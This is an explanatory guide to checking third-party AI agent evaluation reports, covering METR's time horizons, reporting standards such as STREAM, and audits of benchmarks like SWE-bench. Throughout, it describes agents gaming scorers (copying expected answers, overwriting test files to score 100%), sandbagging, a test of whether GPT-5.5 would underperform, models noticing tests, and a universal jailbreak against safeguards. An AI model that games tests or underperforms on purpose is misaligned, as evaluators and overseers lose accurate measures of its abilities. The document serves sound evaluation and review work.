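# Checking third-party reports on AI agent capabilities: what reviewers must examine and what expertise they need

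## What an agent evaluation report is and why it needs checking

An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and acting in an environment such as a computer's command line. In an agent evaluation, testers give the agent a set of tasks, count how many it completes, and draw a conclusion about its abilities. Companies that build AI models run these tests on their own products, but since 2023 outside organisations have also run them and published reports on the results. Governments, investors and the companies themselves now rely on these reports, but few of these readers could repeat the work, so someone else has to check it. It is not obvious who should do this or what they need to know.

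The *developer* is the company that builds the model. The *evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests the model and reports the result. The *reviewer* is a person or body that checks the evaluator's report. An *empirical reviewer* is a reviewer trained in study design, measurement and statistics, perhaps in economics or psychology, and not necessarily in AI. These roles are easy to confuse because ordinary usage mixes them up. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, used "reviewers" to mean evaluators when he wrote that those with more access form a clearer picture.

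### The evaluators and their readers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the evaluator whose work outsiders can most easily study, because it puts analysis code and data for its best-known measurements online. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, the ability to act autonomously, and weaknesses in their safeguards. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who run them. It also writes for policymakers. For example, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper with an Apollo contact address, sorts scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system according to how severe and persistent the harm would be.

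Developers discuss METR's findings in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. METR also has readers outside AI policy. In April 2026, the Indian Express feature *How do you measure an AI boom?* described Wall Street investors studying METR's main chart for signs that the boom was speeding up or slowing down, and developers competing for the top score on it.

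These reports do not certify that a system is safe. The AI Security Institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to give confident assurance of safety. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and in March 2023 it reported on tests of GPT-4 and Claude that some people took for an audit. In 2024 METR clarified that the tests had been informal pilots or research collaborations, "not providing meaningful oversight". Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and nobody formally expected the results to inform the decision to release. METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had let it test several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and had not let it fine-tune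 the model (train it further on particular tasks). OpenAI wrote in its own system card that a reliable judgement would require both testing the final version and fine-tuning.

METR's role has grown a good deal since then. By November 2026 it listed fifteen evaluation reports, twelve done in partnership with developers and three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, done without company involvement. Its *Updates* page lists pre-release evaluations, such as that of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and commentaries on developers' own risk reports. METR also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Yet "audit" is probably still too strong a word for most of this work, because METR still describes its evaluations as partly a way to pilot arrangements for third-party testing, and access remains at the companies' discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly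 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### One evaluation from start to finish

Standards for what an evaluator should disclose are new, so what readers get to see varies from report to report. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to two of these standards. STREAM sets out the information developers should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far covers chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 addresses the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. The time-horizon evaluation behind METR's chart is a good example to examine because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the whole procedure.

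An evaluation starts with a *task suite*, the set of tasks on which METR tests an agent. METR's January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs each task to be self-contained, with a success condition that a program can check. It tells readers how many tasks there are, which collections they come from and its estimate of how long each takes a person. METR keeps some tasks private, so readers have to trust that the instructions make sense and that the suite has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

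METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (an average that is less affected by one very slow attempt). The result is a *human baseline*, the measured time or success rate of people on the same tasks. Readers see a single duration for each task, but that duration depends on many choices. The AI Security Institute lists several: whether participants could use the internet, how long they had, whether they had any incentive to do well, and how expert they were. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that it rates at eight hours or more. The other 26 durations are estimates.

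A model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a *harness*, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. (METR often calls this a scaffold.) METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a harness, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Drawing out a model's best performance this way is called *elicitation*. METR uses different tasks from those in the real test, since tuning a harness on the test itself would inflate the score. A reader may learn which harness METR used, but not how much better the agent would have done after another month of elicitation. The AI Security Institute admitted in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match the best performance a well-motivated user might get. A low score may also result from *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test, and the score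 alone cannot distinguish this from inability.

METR then runs every task six times independently, for a total of roughly a thousand runs by its own estimate, and caps the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. In theory this takes a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Every run produces a *transcript*, the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote and did. Transcripts are the best evidence of why an agent passed or failed, but outsiders do not get them for an unreleased model. Most METR staff can't see them either. According to METR (2026), only the researchers on a given evaluation can see such a model's output, and they work in a secret copy of the code.

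Next a *scorer*, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR's scorers for these tasks are automatic, and an agent can sometimes satisfy a program without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file and copying it. Getting a high score through a shortcut that does not show the ability the evaluator wants to test is called *reward hacking*. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual review, and then several people check the suspicious runs and settle the final scores. A reader of the published success rates therefore has to trust both the search and all these decisions, because a shortcut that nobody noticed counts as a success.

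Scoring open-ended tasks depends more on the scorer's judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest capability update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the update's tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own staff found none of the designs useful. The staff are well placed to judge, but another team cannot repeat their judgement the way it could rerun a program.

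METR then fits a statistical model that turns the scores into one number, the *time horizon*. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For example, a cookery book might list the time a trained chef needs for each recipe. A trainee's chance of success falls as the recipes get longer, from nearly certain for a ten-minute omelette to almost none for a two-day wedding cake. If the chance is about 50% for two-hour recipes, the trainee's 50% time horizon is two hours. The time the trainee spends cooking doesn't affect this figure, because the two hours are how long the chef needs.

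An agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR put GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it has even chances of success, at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

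Readers normally see the estimate with a range around it, and the range can be very wide. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The agent had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite, and the November update added much longer tasks. Readers who don't check the code and data have to trust that the curve was fitted properly.

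The evaluation ends with a written conclusion, which is the part that other people repeat. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since its tasks are tidier than most paid work and resemble what a newcomer with little context could do. Some people have drawn stronger conclusions from the chart. The Star (2026), which also ran *How do you measure an AI boom?*, described technology optimists citing it as proof that human-level AI is close and chief executives making radical changes of strategy. The test suite alone cannot establish *external validity*, which is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November 2026 that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter real research tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest.

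### Why an independent report still needs checking

A developer may hope that its model looks capable to customers and harmless to regulators, and this can influence which tests it runs and which it publishes. An outside evaluator that takes no payment from developers, such as METR, is much less exposed to that pressure, though perhaps not wholly free of it. Mother Jones reported that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even a fully independent evaluator can get wrong results, because a bug in the scorer can pass runs that should fail, and a badly worded task can make a capable agent fail.

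METR has found errors in its own evaluations. When it revised its task suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and altered 53 more (40% in total), generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. Together with 73 added tasks, these changes helped to raise METR's estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and to cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The new figures mostly fell within the old error ranges, and some of the movement was random noise. METR found and published these faults itself, but they had been in the suite since the first paper in March 2025, while the chart was becoming famous. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis that had affected its measurements. Nothing in METR's accounts suggests that a developer contributed to any of these errors.

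Some weaknesses come from choices that an evaluator may not regard as mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that METR had based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own staff's peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, noticed that METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, and recalculated the results without that assumption. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This recalculation is a pseudonymous blog post with mostly AI-written code, so it should be reviewed too, but it shows that someone outside METR can check much of the analysis with the public data.

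An uncorrected error would also spread to other sources. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page copies its figures directly from METR's analysis, so a horizon that appears in both places comes from a single measurement, which many people might mistake for two independent ones.

Outsiders cannot always recheck the findings in this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for anyone else to check.

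## Checking what the report claims

A reviewer should begin with the report's conclusion, because it is hard to judge the tasks or the statistics without knowing what they are meant to support. Suppose the headline is that Agent A can break into company networks. This could mean that Agent A succeeded once in fifty attempts on a practice network that nobody was defending, or that it would usually succeed against a real bank. Hardly any result would refute the headline, since "can" is compatible with almost any number of failures. The reviewer has to rewrite it so that some result would count against it, for example "With these tools and at most this much computing, Agent A takes over at least 30% of small office networks like the twelve in the test." A success rate of 10% would be strong evidence against that version. The new version also depends heavily on whether real office networks are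 like those twelve, so the reviewer should check that.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) divides the claims in evaluation reports into three kinds, each of which needs different evidence. The simplest is that a system has some capability. To support this claim, the evaluator should give the agent the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, then report the setup, its cost and why it is a fair test of the capability. If scores were still rising at the largest budget, as they were in one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the evaluator should report the result as a lower bound.

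A low success rate can also be less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt costs $20 and has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked will pay an average of $400 per success. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

If the claim is that one system is better than another, treating the systems equally matters more than putting maximum effort into each. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same and uses one harness, or a few chosen in advance, for every system. OpenAI gives METR's time horizon as an example, because METR uses a common task suite and a small set of harnesses, and re-evaluated models when it changed the suite. A standard harness may lack something a particular model needs, so a fair comparison can still understate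 what that model could do.

Testing a claim about safeguards (the filters, monitors and other protections around a model) requires an attack as strong as the one the safeguards should withstand. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that gets past the safeguards on many requests. They then built a harness that kept reapplying it over long exchanges. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resist those. OpenAI adds that giving the attacker an unrealistically large budget would exaggerate the danger.

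A common error in reports is to use evidence for one of these claims to support another. If Agent A scores 40% and Agent B 30% with the same harness, the evaluator may have grounds for ranking them, but not for telling a regulator that neither could reach 60%. Similarly, if a model refuses half the tasks because of its safeguards, the refusals don't show that it is unable to do them.

OpenAI also lists five hazards that can distort a score: reward hacking, refusals, contamination (the model saw the tasks or answers in training, or found them during the test), broken tasks and sandbagging. Reward hacking and contamination raise scores, so they matter most when a report claims that an agent can do something. Refusals, sandbagging and most broken tasks lower scores, so they matter most when it claims that the agent can't. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the raw successes implied a time horizon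 of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR discounted the successes that people reviewing the runs judged to be reward hacking, so readers need to know which rule produced the number they see.

Sometimes a score is valid but supports a weaker claim than the report makes. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it know that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag (deliberately underperform) in this test, which is weaker than the claim that it does not sandbag in general.

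OpenAI has a stake in this guidance because outside evaluators test its models. It asks them to run those models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. Codex may well suit OpenAI's models best. OpenAI also makes its list of what to disclose subject to security and confidentiality, and the developer often decides what is confidential. A footnote excludes claims about what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users, so reviewers of reports on those claims need other guidance. But the advice is not simply self-serving, because stronger elicitation would tend to make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous as well as more capable. The distinction between the three kinds of claim seems sound regardless of OpenAI's stake.

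### Whether the test fits the claim

Once the claim is clear, the reviewer can check construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability in the claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for evaluators, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they measure it, state what the definition leaves out, and test separate skills separately. A reviewer can ask whether the evaluator did each of these. Suppose every task in a cybersecurity suite starts with the agent clicking through a website. An agent that is good at finding security flaws but bad at navigating websites will fail, and the evaluator will record poor cybersecurity skills. The reviewer should ask what besides the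 ability in the claim could raise or lower a score.

The network also warns that evaluators who want automatic scoring tend to choose tasks that a program can mark, which may not be the tasks that people care about. It therefore asks evaluators to justify the decision to automate scoring, and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

To check external validity, reviewers need to ask what would change outside the test. An agent might be good at finding bugs in small, tidy programs but do poorly on a company's million lines of old code. The evaluator would then have measured a real ability but would be wrong to claim that it carries over. An agent may also behave differently if something in a task suggests that it is a test, and the network points out that a model can notice this without mentioning it. External validity also has some legal weight, because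 the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate it, along with internal validity and reproducibility.

Psychologists ask these questions about intelligence tests, and economists ask them when judging whether a pilot programme in one town would work in another. An empirical reviewer should recognise the questions even if the tasks are unfamiliar.

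The network, though, excludes agent evaluations from its scope because they raise extra problems, such as how to design the harness and the sealed-off environment in which the agent acts. It also excludes interpreting results, testing safeguards and testing what models tend to do. It says many of its practices apply to agents, and refers evaluators to four other works: NIST AI 800-2, METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*, Rabanser and colleagues' *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and Zhu and colleagues' *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

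NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is probably the closest thing to official guidance on the question the network left open, because one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST AI 800-2 covers agents as well as language models, but only in automated benchmarks, and is mainly for the technical staff who run them. NIST issued it in January 2026 as a draft for public comment, and the network was still citing that draft in July. Princeton researchers responded with Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which drew NIST's attention to their findings on how reliable agents are.

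More guidance is coming. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, including evaluations of agents. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next documents. For now, a reviewer who thinks an evaluator has read too much into an agent's score has to argue from general principles, because there is no agreed rule to cite.

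### What readers need to find in the report

A reviewer can answer all these questions only if the report contains enough information. The most detailed attempt to specify that information is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations to which METR staff contributed. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test addresses, how the test is built and scored, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point if it meets only a stated minimum. McCaslin and colleagues don't think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report that falls short on any of the criteria.

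Several criteria require the evaluator to make a claim that could turn out false. Under one, the evaluator must state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but one that scores above 60% may or may not have it, so the evaluator needs to do more tests. The same test can therefore be strong evidence for one conclusion and weak evidence for its opposite, which readers can easily miss when a report gives only the score. The other two criteria cover what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

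STREAM is a standard for reporting only, so a badly designed evaluation could get full marks if its report described the bad design clearly. The report would still let readers spot the problem.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, used it in October 2025 to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025). Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully satisfied 8, at least one partly satisfied another 8, and none even partly satisfied the remaining 7. None of the three gave an example question from its tests, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests usually met far fewer criteria than the three reports combined. Google DeepMind's report, for instance, met at most 5 of the 19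 applicable criteria for any one test.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later ran their recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier format may have hidden the difference. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three (though on one test the experts had taken a harder version). Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers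 couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

These findings cover three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were published before STREAM existed and were among the more detailed of their time. The grading took judgement, although the graders sent their assessments to the companies for correction. Reviewers can use them to decide which omissions to look for, but the findings are much weaker evidence of how common those omissions are now or in evaluators' own reports.

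Most of STREAM would apply to reports on agents. McCaslin and colleagues expected it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and they had already written some clauses with agents in mind. These clauses cover the number of subtasks, the criteria for success and how the evaluator checked them, the harness, the tools and the environment. The criteria on human baselines would matter even more for agents than they do in biology, because a time horizon is expressed in terms of how long tasks take humans. The main gap is that none of the 28 criteria covers how the evaluator looked for reward hacking or sandbagging, or how confirmed cases affected the score. OpenAI's playbook does cover this, so a reviewer of an agent report would benefit from using both.

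### What evaluators can keep back

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should by default disclose as much as they can, including any conflict of interest. Readers need details to interpret a result, decide whether it applies to their own situation, find flaws in the method and, where feasible, repeat the work. The institute accepts three reasons for withholding information: test questions about weapons or cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous, a full account of a successful jailbreak would tell others how to do it, and developers may end up training new models on published tasks.

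The third reason is a particular problem for reviewers because reading the tasks is the best way to check construct validity, but publishing them can spoil the test. Holding back a few tasks doesn't help much, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar tasks and train on those. ISED Canada therefore concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on the public and private tasks. If it does much better on the public ones, and the two sets are otherwise alike, contamination is a likely explanation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that takes secrecy further by testing models on data they cannot have seen.

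An evaluator that keeps nearly all its tasks private can and should still publish how many there are, how it made and checked them, what counts as success, and one typical example with any dangerous details removed. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. For anything too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows the evaluator to show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then states publicly what it found. The public then has to trust that body instead of the organisation that wrote the report.

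Commercial secrecy is more contentious as a reason for redaction. It was one of the reasons given for Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment of the company's research speed, but ISED Canada does not include it among the three reasons it accepts. McCaslin and colleagues are more lenient and don't ask developers to publish proprietary methods. If the evidence for a claim is missing and no independent body has seen it, a reviewer can report that outsiders cannot confirm the claim, without settling whether the company is entitled to its secrets.

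### An example: a time horizon of a few hours

In January 2026 METR published a note in which a main author of its time-horizon paper listed the ways people misread the measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was then 4 hours 49 minutes, but it was so uncertain that the note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A careful summary would be that, on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person about five hours, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time. A newspaper might instead report that "AI can now work alone for nearly five hours", which is a misreading because the estimate measures how long the tasks take a skilled person, and agents are usually much faster when they succeed.

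The author also rejects the inference that an employer can hand over any task shorter than five hours, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR cannot say how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability. To find out, it would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length, with hardly any faulty ones. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to estimate its 99% time horizon as zero.

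The words "tasks like METR's" also matter. METR applied the same method to other kinds of work and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. A gap that size would reduce 4 hours 49 minutes to between three and seven minutes. For making coffee in the real world, the author put the horizon of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes. Someone who quotes a time horizon without naming the kind of work therefore leaves out a factor that can make more difference than several years of progress.

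Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, and automatic scoring may widen the gap. Developers can train models on anything a program can score, so the author thinks it is hard to build automatically scored tests that don't overestimate how agents would do in real work. Task length may not predict difficulty everywhere. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it, and the author does not know why.

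An economist or psychologist who has never trained a model could get this far, since it mostly takes careful reading and some measurement theory. They would need more help assessing the explanations for the results. For example, the author attributes the short horizons on computer-use tasks partly to poor perception, and judging whether a better harness would fix that takes some knowledge of AI.

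The author is more confident about the trend than about any one model's horizon. The paper estimated that horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in the human times would hardly change that rate. The claim that progress sped up in 2025 is weaker, because it relies on the longest tasks, few of which METR had timed. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the author's, pointed out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration if its estimates for the rest are consistently too high or too low.

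## Checking the tasks, the scoring and the human comparison

Once a reviewer has established exactly what the report claims, they can check the tasks behind the claim one by one. A task is sound if an agent can pass it if and only if it has the ability being tested. Scores will be too high if a shortcut lets agents pass without the ability, and too low if the task is unfair or impossible.

τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, had shortcuts in many of its airline tasks. In these tasks a customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking records are the same at the end as at the start. An agent that looks up the rules and refuses will pass, but so will one that does nothing. Such tasks made up 38% of the airline set. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous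 Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38%, beating a real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

Any reviewer who can run the tasks can look for both faults. An agent that does nothing or submits nonsense should score zero, and a correct solution should always pass. Checking that correct solutions pass is harder, because the evaluator has often built the scorer around one reference solution, which will pass even if the scorer rejects other correct ones. The reviewer therefore needs to have someone who does this work for a living solve the task in their own way, and then check whether the scorer accepts the result.

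### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues, most of them academics, distinguish two kinds of validity in an evaluation. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer records a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. A score is good evidence of the ability only if the evaluation has both.

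Their checklist has ten items on task validity. Evaluators should specify software versions, make sure that any outside web services work, and stop the run if one fails. They should remove anything left from earlier runs, keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them, and freeze the environment so it doesn't change after release. They should also check the reference answers and the set-up, prove that each task is possible by writing a program that solves it, and investigate odd results in trial runs, such as repeated failures on easy tasks, which may mean the tasks are impossible.

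The items on outcome validity depend on what is being scored. A scorer that searches an agent's reply for the right answer should accept other wordings, account for negation, and fail a reply that lists every possible answer. If the agent writes code, someone should have checked that the tests are correct and cover unusual inputs. If the agent has to change something, such as a booking, the scorer should accept every legitimate end state and check that the agent changed nothing else. An evaluator who uses a language model as the scorer should show how often its scores match those given by people. The rest of the checklist covers reporting, including whether a benchmark's makers admit its known flaws and estimate their effect on scores.

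Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The makers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

The worst fault was in SWE-Lancer, which tests agents on freelance programming jobs. The scoring tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. It could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. A reviewer has to read transcripts to find out whether any agent did this.

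Other faults were less dramatic. KernelBench tests whether agents can write programs for graphics chips. Its scorer ran each program on random numbers but always arranged them in the same shape and memory layout, so it passed programs that would have failed on other shapes or layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this inflated scores by 31 percentage points. In WebArena, where agents use websites, lenient scoring raised results by at most 5.2%.

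OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, erred in the other direction. Websites had changed since its tasks were written, and this broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the section on the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues report that this made one leading agent's score 28 points too low. Those 13 tasks are 28% of the section, so the score was that far off only if the agent would have solved all of them had they worked. It may be safer to treat the 28 points as an upper limit.

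Some faults take specialist knowledge to spot. CVE-Bench, which Zhu and several of the same colleagues had built, tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes the database pause and learns something from the delay. The scorer checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, but the command can appear there without ever running. An agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. Someone who had carried out such attacks would probably notice the problem. Another fault in CVE-Bench took less expertise to spot. Agents kept succeeding at an attack that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server, because they could contact the server themselves.

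Zhu and colleagues picked ten open benchmarks, covering a range of abilities, from those that major developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards. Seven out of ten is therefore not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general, and the makers may have repaired some of the ten since. The checklist gives one point for each item satisfied, so a missing piece of documentation lowers the total as much as a fault that lets an agent score 100%. A reviewer would do better to ask how far each fault could change an agent's score than to add up the checklist points.

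Some evaluators now assess their own work against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a test of whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, includes such an assessment. A separate agent computes the scores on data that the tested agent never sees. Another agent, which the researchers had checked against human judgement, looks for cheating. The main gap the paper acknowledges is the lack of a human baseline.

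### What audits of individual tasks found

A checklist can show that nobody verified the tests, but someone still has to read them. OpenAI has read them three times for SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The scorer then runs hidden tests taken from the project's own fix.

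In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 of these tasks, then kept 500 and named the set SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), even though all of them had passed the 2024 review.

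The most common fault was a test that required something that was not in the description. In one task, the hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name crashes. In about a fifth of the 138 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one project's developers had fixed three problems together. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. A software tester could find these faults by comparing each test with the description line by line.

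The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests are one reason for failing, so they should be more common among these tasks than among the other 362. If those 362 were all sound, 16.4% of the 500 would be faulty. The real share is probably higher, partly because choosing failed tasks tends to leave out those whose tests are too lenient and let wrong solutions pass. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect solutions.

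Unfair tasks can also expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, yet the model's written reasoning named the setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. The model had most likely learned this in training. A reviewer with a list of such tasks should therefore look closely at any agent that passes them.

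OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit began with an automatic filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. They formed their own view before they saw the software's analysis, which is good practice. The engineers objected more often that tests were too lenient, choosing this as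 the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

OpenAI divided both totals by 731, the number of tasks in the whole public set, to get 27.4% and 34.1%. These percentages could be too low, because nobody looked as hard at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, or too high, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks and may have expected to find faults. OpenAI could have estimated both errors by mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were. Someone trained in experimental design should notice this without reading any code.

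The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, but on either count fewer than 73% of the tasks were sound. So even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed some broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorization.

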